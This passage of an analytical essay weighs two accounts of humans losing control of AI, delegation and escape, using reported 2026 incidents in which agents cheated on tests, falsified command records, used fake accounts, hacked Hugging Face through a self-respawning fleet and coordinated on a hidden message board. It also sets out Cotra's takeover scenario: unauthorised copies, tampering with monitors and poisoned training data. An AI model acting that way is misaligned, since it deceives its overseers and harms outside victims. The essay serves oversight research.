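GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back for practical reasons may go ahead when the attack is easier. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reported in September that OpenAI's models got worse from one release to the next. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently when it takes them to be real.

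The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but the reason is unclear. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The blackmail tests had the same problem, and adding more simulated scenarios is unlikely to solve it if the models keep getting better at recognising them.

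### Counting incidents

METR had warned of something like the July incidents a few months before they happened. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent four weeks assessing the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a secondary summary, reports that METR analysed 44 misalignment incidents, that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitoring systems caught more than 80% of misbehaviour, though only in artificial scenarios.

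The list has grown since then. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets, and Anthropic has found four of its own besides the one at the institute. In August, the Guardian reported on a study that had found a sharp rise in incidents. It is tempting to read such a rise as agents getting worse, but the number of incidents on record depends on several things at once:

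recorded incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share disclosed

If companies ran twice as many agents and noticed twice as large a share of the incidents, the count of known incidents would quadruple without any agent behaving worse. The count would still matter because the harm to victims depends on the total number of attacks, but only the rate of incidents per run measures how the agents behave.

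Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much the share of incidents noticed can vary. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts and a fourth case, from January, turned up only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The UK institute has also been searching its old transcripts, and had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

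Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about eight in a billion. The rate for Mythos 5 at the institute was nine in 43, or about one in five, which is some 25 million times higher. A company can't use either rate to predict how often Claude would misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's first scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, so most of the agents probably had no way to attack an outsider. By contrast, the institute gave one model a very hard task with internet access and no filters.

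The samples are also small. The five models that did nothing wrong at the institute had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still have a 13% chance of getting through nine without an incident. The totals also depend on the unit counted. The institute's 19 actions came mostly from a single agent's sustained efforts, so one could equally report them as ten bad runs or one bad incident, and one could count the Hugging Face attack as one incident or 700.

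Counts are more useful for showing that something can happen and under what conditions. Agents from several developers have now attacked real outsiders, so the cause can't be a quirk of one company's training. The best-documented cases all come from hacking tests, where one would look for this behaviour, but where developers also switch off the safeguards.

### Which steps of an escape took place

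The seven steps that an escape requires give a better idea than a count of how close these agents came to ending human control.

| Step | Hugging Face attack | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| A conflicting goal | A passing score by a forbidden route | Completing the task at strangers' expense |
| Awareness of oversight | Detailed theories about the scorer, some of them wrong | Reacted when someone challenged it in public |
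| Concealment | Some falsified records | Fake identities and edited activity |
| Leaving the permitted environment | Got onto the internet and into outside servers | Already had internet access and did not break out of the sandbox |
| Computing power and money | Used other organisations' machines as a base for the attack | No sign of an attempt |
| Persisting | Messages outlasted the agents that wrote them | Accounts and instructions outlasted the agent that left them |
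| Resisting recovery | Lost access when Hugging Face locked them out | Stopped within an hour |

The early steps clearly happened at OpenAI, at least in part. The fourth step is only half complete, because an agent also has to take its weights with it, and the Hugging Face agents were looking for information about a scorer, not a new place to run. The institute says its incident was not an escape from a sandbox. In Anthropic's four cases, the agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the agents connected.

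None of the agents became independent for long. They ran on their operators' machines and stopped working when those runs ended. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, one agent considered creating new ones but decided to wait, and another told the board that its line of work was dead. Neither response resembled an attempt to stay free. The agents had hardly tried to become independent, so the incidents provide little evidence of how they would have fared if they had. Air and colleagues' replication experiments provide better evidence, and they showed rapid improvement against weak targets.

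A project can outlast every agent working on it without anyone copying any weights, although the table of steps also assumes that a copy of an agent has to survive. In both incidents, later agents used what earlier ones had left. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with more time, and a later wave of agents found the board after 13 July and picked up the first group's methods. At the institute, an agent left messages on the public site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. Such a project continues only if the operators keep launching new agents, so they could end it by stopping.

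The investigators did not find a goal beyond the task. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's bias probably came from a drive to finish its work, though they admit this is hard to establish. These agents acquired access, tools and allies because these helped with the task. That is a kind of power-seeking, but the agents showed no sign of the longer-term concerns in Carlsmith's account and had no use for what they had gained once the task was over. This may not hold for agents with larger tasks, since an agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years would have a use for power throughout that time.

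### Two readings and the word "rogue"

On one reading, agents knowingly crossed boundaries together in the July incidents. The main evidence is the agents' own reasoning. Those at OpenAI recognised that the attack was unethical, and nearly all of those active on the board at the time joined it anyway. Their instructions had been clear about the permitted route. Isolation, the main protection against agents acting together, failed within about a day and a half of the restart. Mythos 5 kept attacking in circumstances where, when asked, it said it would be harming a real person. The institute called this the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

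On the other reading, the agents were cheating on a test, and the people running it made that possible. OpenAI set agents impossible tasks and let them run for days, even though it had already had a warning. Agents had gained administrator access to the same internal store on 26 June and were already leaving each other messages there, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store and restarted the experiments on 7 July. It later said in a presentation that agents had been using message boards in training since May. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch its agents as they worked, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the scope of the task. The institute had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that well-trained models wouldn't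 need to be told.

The word "rogue" seems fair, at least for OpenAI's agents, if it means only that they acted outside their permissions when they had reason to know better. People who object to it have a good case if it implies that the agents had purposes of their own. It also fits badly with METR's term "rogue deployment". OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face and knew they were running, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, although nobody had authorised what they did. The word also draws attention away from the company that launched tens of thousands of agents on a partly broken benchmark.

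The two readings are compatible, because one is mostly about what the agents were willing to do and the other about what allowed them to do it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts both, attributing the company's own incidents and the institute's to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

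The readings differ on what would happen if operators fixed the conditions. The replays give some support to the second reading, since an explicit instruction stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 cases. But instructions did not stop the agents at OpenAI, and in some of the institute's runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Solvable tasks, clear limits and live monitoring would probably prevent most such incidents without making the models less willing to misbehave. Monitoring may work less well than operators expect. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound permissible.

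The institute found no clear sign that anything like this happened outside tests, and its absence there would also support the second reading. But Anthropic's researchers point to "MJ Rathbun", an autonomous agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was far less serious than breaking into a company, but it was not a response to an impossible benchmark.

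In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff fears are weaker evidence than transcripts, and the Axios report doesn't establish whether the models were pursuing anything beyond their tasks. But these employees have seen models that outsiders haven't. Unreleased models can also do harm, since an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

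## How delegation and escape can feed each other

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, but they had days to do it because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and wasn't watching them closely. Evidence for one account therefore needn't count against the other. Whether people grant an AI system power or it takes power is a separate question from whether the system is misaligned.

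### Power granted and power taken

| | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| People grant the power | The freight company's agents set prices as instructed until no employee could | A company promotes an agent that did well in every trial but has a goal of its own |
| The AI takes the power | A chemical plant's control system refuses a command because obeying would cause an explosion | The laboratory's agent copies itself to an outside server |

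The freight company is a standard case of delegation, and the copying agent is a standard case of escape. The other two cases fit neither account well. The chemical plant is a version of a case Barrett and colleagues describe, in which an AI understands a system's purpose better than the person in charge and disobeys because obeying would be unsafe. The designers would probably approve of the refusal, but the operator can no longer direct the plant and may be unable to tell a well-founded refusal from the start of an escape.

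The promoted agent is more worrying, because it doesn't need to escape. Ajeya Cotra compared people who promote such an agent to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He learns little from interviews, work trials and references, since a candidate who means to rob him can do well in all of them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) quotes this analogy to support the argument that people will lose control of the future in two ways. They will give most decisions to AI once it makes better decisions than they do, and AI will also be able to manipulate the situation to take decisions that nobody gave it. The argument therefore covers both rows of the table.

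The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even if it makes many decisions while carrying out their will. That is true of chess engines and route planners. But "carrying out their will" assumes that the software is aligned, and the eight-year-old choosing whom to hire can't check that. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would also look like good hires until they stopped cooperating.

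### Cotra's scenario, step by step

In August 2026, Cotra described how a hidden group of agents might take over an AI company and then much more. She published this as her own view, not as a finding of METR or her fellow investigators. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) quotes the main steps, and Cotra gave a fuller version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026).

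The scenario starts with agents much like those of July, stuck on impossible tasks. They gain the kind of access an employee has and use it to launch new agents, perhaps a hundred, perhaps ten thousand, with monitoring switched off. At first these copies only help the original agents cheat. Because they have no task or budget of their own, they can work on this for much longer than the July agents could.

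| Step | What people contribute by delegating | What the AI does against their will |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue deployment starts | They let agents run for long periods on research machines | Agents launch copies that nobody authorised |
| It weakens the safeguards | They rely on AI to monitor and investigate AI | Agents tamper with monitoring or get the AI monitors to collude |
| Stronger models join | They keep training new models and paying for computing power | Agents recruit each new model or poison its training data |
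| The company hands over its research and operations | All of it | Nothing new, as long as the agents stay hidden |
| The agents control the company and its future models | They no longer follow the work well enough to notice | Agents steer the work towards their own ends |
| The agents seize physical power | Governments and armed forces have come to depend on the models | Agents turn that dependence against them |

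Even without the resistance in the last column, the company would hand over its research and might end up in the freight company's position. If the company did not delegate, the rogue deployment would steal computing power, but staff would still run everything else. Cotra also expects the handover to hide the rogue deployment, which she said on the Dwarkesh Podcast would be "buried beneath the ocean of people voluntarily handing off stuff to AI agents".

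There is some evidence for the first step. According to OpenAI's report, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, after the period that Cotra and her colleagues investigated. The agents' activity was conspicuous, and OpenAI shut them down quickly. Patel has pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment from that week, though he doubts there was one. METR's earlier finding that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment also supports the first step. Nobody has yet seen a rogue deployment that survives once people look for it.

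The motive is harder to establish. The July agents barely thought about humans, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting facts about the incident, but she doubts it will last. The agents took their ideas about the scorer from a published paper. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have worked just as hard at fooling humans, for example by reading staff messages on Slack and going quiet when someone became suspicious. She argues that this would have been no harder than what they did.

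That seems right about concealment, but it doesn't explain why agents whose only goal was to pass a test would still be recruiting new models months later. Cotra answers that a group set up to help with cheating would change over time, and might come to work mainly to keep itself going. This isn't far-fetched, since the July message board outlasted the agents that started it. But no one has observed a group of agents acquiring a lasting goal in this way.

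Slower AI progress might help less than one would hope. Cotra grants that it would give people more chances to notice the rogue agents. But each new model that joined them would also make the group harder to find, so she isn't confident that people would catch it even with twice as long.

### How to read "more than 50% of the way"

Cotra also wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was a personal impression, not a probability. She was comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how deceptive they were. These all describe what agents are inclined to do, and none has a scale with an identifiable halfway point.

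Cotra separately forecast that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a persistent, hidden rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by then, and asked which superweapon or robot army would be ready in time. She expanded the post on 30 August to explain that she meant only the first step.

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to how the incident was described, criticising the "breathless headlines" about rogue AI. Platformer reports that investors dismissed the resulting talk of a slowdown as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which leading companies use rules to keep out competitors. That suspicion may be fair, but it has no bearing on what the agents did. A more practical objection is that computing power is scarce and expensive, so somebody would notice ten thousand unauthorised agents.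 A well-run company probably would, but OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and Cotra assumes that the rogue agents would use only a small fraction of a very large supply of computing power.

The biggest problem with "halfway" is that the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken. The July agents managed some early steps of an escape and hardly attempted the late ones. If agents had to do the late steps alone, "halfway" would be far too high an estimate. In Cotra's scenario, though, people do much of the remaining work for them, so how much is left depends largely on how much AI companies and governments hand over to AI.

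### What delegation does for a misaligned agent

The seven-step table of an escape can show roughly how much difference this makes. Its invented chances multiplied to 0.0006. Suppose that a company has already given the agent servers, a budget and permission to run indefinitely. The agent no longer needs to leave its environment, find computing power or survive on its own, so those three steps drop out:

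0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008

If nobody reads the AI's logs, its chance of concealing its plans might rise from 50% to 90%. If the company can't work without it, its chance of resisting recovery might rise from 20% to 60%. The product is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.04, roughly seventy times the original figure. These numbers are made up, but the calculation shows that delegation can affect nearly every step.

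Delegating more work to an AI agent doesn't change the 10% chance that it has a conflicting goal to begin with, so the overall chance of escape can't exceed 10%. The exception is when people also delegate the training of new models, because a misaligned system could then pass its goal on to them. AI research is therefore riskier to delegate than freight pricing.

Delegation also removes people who might raise the alarm. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious change was a person who still read strangers' submissions. Agents may be poor substitutes. Of the roughly 1,200 that used the July message board, only a handful considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none did. One reasoned that it had no user to notify, although by then it could have sent an email. Patel suggests that the agents all behaved alike because most were copies of one model with similar instructions,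 so the same thing kept them all quiet. If a company replaces a hundred employees with a hundred copies of a model, the copies may all stay silent about a problem that one of the employees might have reported.

### AI used to investigate AI

AI misbehaviour can in turn lead people to delegate more, because they can't keep up with it unaided. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of a word). If the average was two million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them at an ordinary speed. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to put a collection that size through a model in under seven minutes.

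The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large teams in which agents managed other agents. They say the job would have been completely infeasible otherwise, but the agents did it badly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Altogether the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to trust a lot of the work without checking it.

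The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The agent that summarised this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have made it sound too serious, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

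GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident they would have. In a post archived by The Code, one of them says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but that overseeing AI looks likely to get harder. Cotra worries that future rogue agents could influence the models people use to investigate them. Since those models already make many innocent mistakes, a deliberate one would be hard to spot.

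People can still do some checks that don't depend on an AI's judgement. During their second visit, the investigators picked random messages from the board and searched their data for the agents that had written them. They found only about 30%. OpenAI then gave them a much larger dataset, which provided most of their final account. Without this check, they might have published a report that covered less than a third of the participants without realizing it.

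According to SuperDataScience, the victim, Hugging Face, also used AI, detecting and analysing the attack largely with its own systems. Using AI was probably the right decision for both Hugging Face and the investigators. But it means that a careful company can respond sensibly to every incident and still become more dependent on AI each time.

### Failures of one control loop

Delegation and escape can damage the same parts of a system. Barrett and colleagues show this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety-critical engineering. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Whoever is in charge has a mental model of the system and rules for when to step in. They send commands, such as a software update or a shutdown, and receive feedback, such as logs. Control can fail at any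 point in this loop.

Feedback is useless if people stop reading it, as the freight company's managers did, or if an agent falsifies it. In about 7% of the July transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but more ambitious ones would have been harder to find.

People can misunderstand the system because they have forgotten how it works, because it has changed, or because the AI behaved well only while they were testing it. They may also overestimate its abilities and rely on it for work it can't do. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had found a way to exploit the shared software store. On Patel's reading of the company's report, they didn't know that the agents had built a large message board there, and their fix removed it only by accident.

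The last kind of failure involves commands. Barrett and colleagues describe people who realise that they should shut a system down but don't, because their revenue, an essential service or their own reputation depends on it. Others relax the rules after a period without accidents, which may only have been luck. In these failures of delegation nobody gives the command, whereas in an escape someone gives it and it doesn't work. For instance, an AI might tamper with the system that checks who is giving orders, and then treat its rightful operator as an impostor.

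Something like this happened at Hugging Face, where deleting the attackers' processes would not have been enough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel quoted the company's technical report, which describes a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* reproduces one of the methods, in which a short program fetched new instructions from a public text-sharing site each time the agents submitted something, so every new sandbox was compromised from the start. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters.

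The method also explains why slow decline and sudden failure often go together. Controls weaken over the years as people grow complacent, and then some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators tend to fix whatever set off the accident and leave the other weaknesses in place. By this reasoning, the agent that started the message board matters less than the months in which OpenAI's staff failed to notice that agents were building such boards.

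Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple case, in which human controllers are in charge of a single system that contains AI. They left out groups of interacting agents and systems that improve themselves, both of which would be needed to analyse Cotra's scenario. They also left out situations with no single controller, which an analysis of gradual disempowerment would have to cover. The loop is therefore a good way to find out what failed in a particular organisation, but it can't show how likely either account is for society as a whole.

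### Two questions to ask of any case

Because neglect and sabotage can break the same part of the loop, it helps to ask whether people would have kept control if the AI had been obedient, and whether they would have kept it if they had continued checking. "Checking" has to mean the checks that people used to do or had good reason to set up. If it included every possible check, the answer to the second question would nearly always be yes, since hardly any agent could escape if a person understood and approved its every action.

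| Case | If the AI had been obedient | If people had kept checking |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Lost anyway, because the agents were obedient | Kept, provided that the checking left staff who could still set prices |
| Laboratory agent | Kept | Lost anyway, if the laboratory had dropped no checks |
| Hugging Face attack | Kept | Probably kept, since OpenAI had had warnings in June |
| Cotra's scenario | Uncertain, because the company would still have handed over its research | Probably kept, if the checks had found the rogue agents early |

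In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could still end the agents' runs, so control here means only the ability to keep them to their task. Both answers are yes or probably yes, so either change might have prevented the attack. Casey Newton of Platformer, quoted by Pixel Envy, likewise argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even if they don't fully control them.

Sometimes people can lose control of an AI even though it obeys them and they are supervising it. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI may act so much faster than its operators that they can't respond in time. An obedient trading system could ruin a bank this way while attentive staff watched. The mistake in that case would be connecting the system at all, and neither obedience nor supervision would make up for it.

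The answers are judgements about events that didn't happen, and they are more reliable when someone can rerun the case. The UK institute's researchers did this with Mythos 5, which nearly always stopped attacking once they explicitly told it not to. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face attack with its main model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and even the company's own researchers no longer have access.

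## Capabilities and warning signs that tell the accounts apart

Those two questions help investigators after control has been lost. To act sooner, people need to know what AI must be able to do before each kind of loss becomes possible, and which signs would show that it has begun.

### Average performance and rare successes

A company hands work to AI when doing so costs less on average, counting the cost of mistakes. Suppose a job takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, and the person gets it wrong 5% of the time. An agent does it for $20 and gets it wrong 10% of the time. If each mistake costs $500 to fix, the job costs an average of $325 with the person and $70 with the agent, so the company switches and accepts twice as many mistakes. If each mistake costs $10,000, the job costs an average of $800 with the person and $1,020 with the agent, so the person keeps it.

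AI passes this test for some kinds of work and fails it for others, even at the companies that build it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They manage 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). Some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day using them. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard for its employees.

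A system that succeeds 46% of the time can still be worth paying for if its failures are easy to spot and retries are cheap, but it leaves people with a lot to do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI also believes it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so OpenAI is delegating how the research is done more than what it is meant to achieve.

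An escape doesn't depend on averages. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent has a probability *p* = 0.001 of escaping each time it is launched, then over *n* = 1,200 independent launches, about the number of agents that used the July message board, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. No company would give its customs paperwork to an agent with the same success rate at that task.

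However, attempts by copies of one model are rarely independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on GPT-5 attempted tasks of about the length it could complete half the time. It always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that nine computer systems in ten have no weakness a model could exploit, and that the model has a 1% chance per attempt against the tenth. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.001, but 1,200 attempts on one randomly chosen system have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success.

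Failed attempts can also expose the agents. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of alerting the operators, who then stop all the agents, the chance that a success comes first is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however many agents try. Dropping human checks therefore matters to the escape account even when the checks catch little, because catching one attempt in a hundred may be enough to stop all the agents.

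Sharing what they learn helps the agents much more than adding more agents does. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each. One agent working alone completes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. But if agents post each completed step, the next agent can start where the last one finished. They need about 10 attempts per step, or 30 in all. Sixty attempts give them about a 95% chance of success, while 60 agents working separately have about a 6% chance.

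The attack on Hugging Face worked much like this relay. One agent found credentials, and another later ran code on the company's servers. But sharing has disadvantages for the agents. Messages leave traces, one discovery can expose all of them, and a mistaken belief, such as the July agents' belief in a second check, can spread as easily as a working method.

A rare success is enough to start an escape, but not to sustain one. A copy that has a 99% chance of surviving each day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. To last longer, it would need to be far more reliable or make new copies faster than people could find them. The late steps of an escape therefore need some of the dependability that a business wants from an agent it relies on.

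### Longer time horizons

Both accounts rely most on the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half its attempts. METR published its latest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the original set (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months, which Bengio and colleagues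 used.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Before METR updated its task suite, it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The new suite has longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of up to that size, a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

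Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons came from crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises. Recent models are well past it, so it doesn't explain the current pace.

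A bigger doubt is how far the results apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks from their own employees. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are, and Anthropic's models may be further ahead. But even if the true gap is only a tenth as large, a company would be unwise to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can do a week of its employees' work.

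For delegation, a longer horizon means fewer natural points for review. Someone who gives an agent one forty-hour task instead of forty one-hour tasks sees results once instead of forty times, unless they arrange to look earlier. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs, and METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people. The reviewer may therefore receive a week's work the next morning. If a careful review takes a tenth as long as the work would have taken a person, the reviewer has four hours of reading and may have five other agents to check.

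For escape, a longer horizon means that an agent can carry out longer plans against its operators. Its chance of completing a given plan could rise steeply as its horizon grows. In a simple model, the agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, so if its 50% horizon is *H* hours, its chance of completing a task of *T* hours is 0.5^(*T*/*H*). The table uses this formula to give the agent's chance of completing an escape plan that would take a skilled person 200 hours, and the length of task it would complete 99% of the time.

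| 50% horizon | Task completed 99% of the time | Chance of completing a 200-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4 minutes | About one in a trillion |
| 20 hours | 17 minutes | 0.1% |
| 40 hours | 35 minutes | 3% |
| 80 hours | 70 minutes | 18% |

Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. If the task length at which it succeeds half the time rose from 20 to 80 hours, it would be about 180 times as likely to complete a 200-hour escape plan, but it would still be highly reliable only on tasks of about an hour. On this model, agents could become capable of an occasional escape well before a careful company would trust them with a whole day's work unchecked.

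The model is crude. METR's results don't show a constant rate of failure, since agents always succeed at some tasks and never at others of the same length. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Its tasks also don't include a defender trying to stop the agent. Many companies are not careful, as the heavy use of full auto-approval shows, so in practice they don't wait for a 99% success rate before delegating.

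METR's tests of judgement are also relevant to both accounts. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet tell how fast models are improving at them.

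Delegation may extend beyond work that computers can check automatically, because companies may hand over judgement before AI is good at it, as the analysts did when they followed an agent whose preferences came from a coin flip. For an escape, weak judgement probably matters more at some steps than at others. An agent that tries a password learns at once whether it worked, but one trying to stay hidden for a year has to judge what people will notice, with little feedback on whether someone is becoming suspicious.

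### Signs to watch for

Each account predicts its own warning signs. Someone can measure all of them, but each can also mislead.

| Account | Warning sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | People review a smaller share of the agents' actions | Compare the log of actions with a record of what people opened, and for how long | The share also falls when people learn where to look |
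| Delegation | Reviewers catch fewer of the bad actions they see | Plant known bad actions among real ones | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own |
| Delegation | Resuming the work without AI takes longer | Switch the AI off for a set period and time the recovery | Staff can prepare for a drill and postpone the hard work until it ends |
| Delegation | Nobody can explain certain decisions | Pick past decisions at random and ask the responsible person for reasons | People can repeat an AI's reasons without understanding them |
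| Escape | Agents exceed their permissions | Count violations per thousand runs, against records that agents can't edit | Vague permissions turn honest mistakes into violations |
| Escape | Agents conceal what they did | Compare their reports with independent logs | Ordinary errors look like lies, and good concealment leaves nothing to find |
| Escape | Agents use resources nobody authorised | Match bills, accounts and running programs with approved jobs | Staff forget to record approvals, and an agent on someone else's machine costs its operator nothing |
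| Escape | Agents behave differently under observation | Run the same task with and without signs of monitoring | A model may see through both versions |

The first two signs are useful only together, because making staff click through more prompts can raise one and lower the other. A company also needs to know whether the people who understand the work are still the ones reviewing it.

The time needed to resume work comes closest to measuring loss of control, because it estimates how hard it would be to regain control. If the freight company had switched off its agents for a week in the second year, it would have lost some business, and the directors would have learned that their staff were forgetting how to set prices. In the fourth year, the same drill would have lost the company most of its contracts. A company that rejects the drill as too expensive already has much of the evidence the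 drill would provide that regaining control would be hard.

Unexplained decisions are a weaker sign, since many decisions were hard to explain before AI. A useful test is to ask people to explain a decision before they can reread the agent's explanation, then change a detail of the case and ask what they would do. Someone who understands the prices, for example, should be able to say how they would change if fuel became 20% more expensive.

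Testing can't easily rule out the signs of escape, because one failure can matter so much. If an agent has committed no violations in 1,000 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in the next 1,200 runs is 97%. But a few hundred jobs are enough to show whether an agent does its work well on average. A company can therefore have good evidence that an agent is worth using and hardly any evidence that launching a thousand copies is safe.

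Most of the table's delegation signs concern people, and an AI company's usual safety tests wouldn't record them. These tests take place before anyone has come to depend on the model, and an otherwise harmless model can be a serious problem in a company that can't do without it.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators

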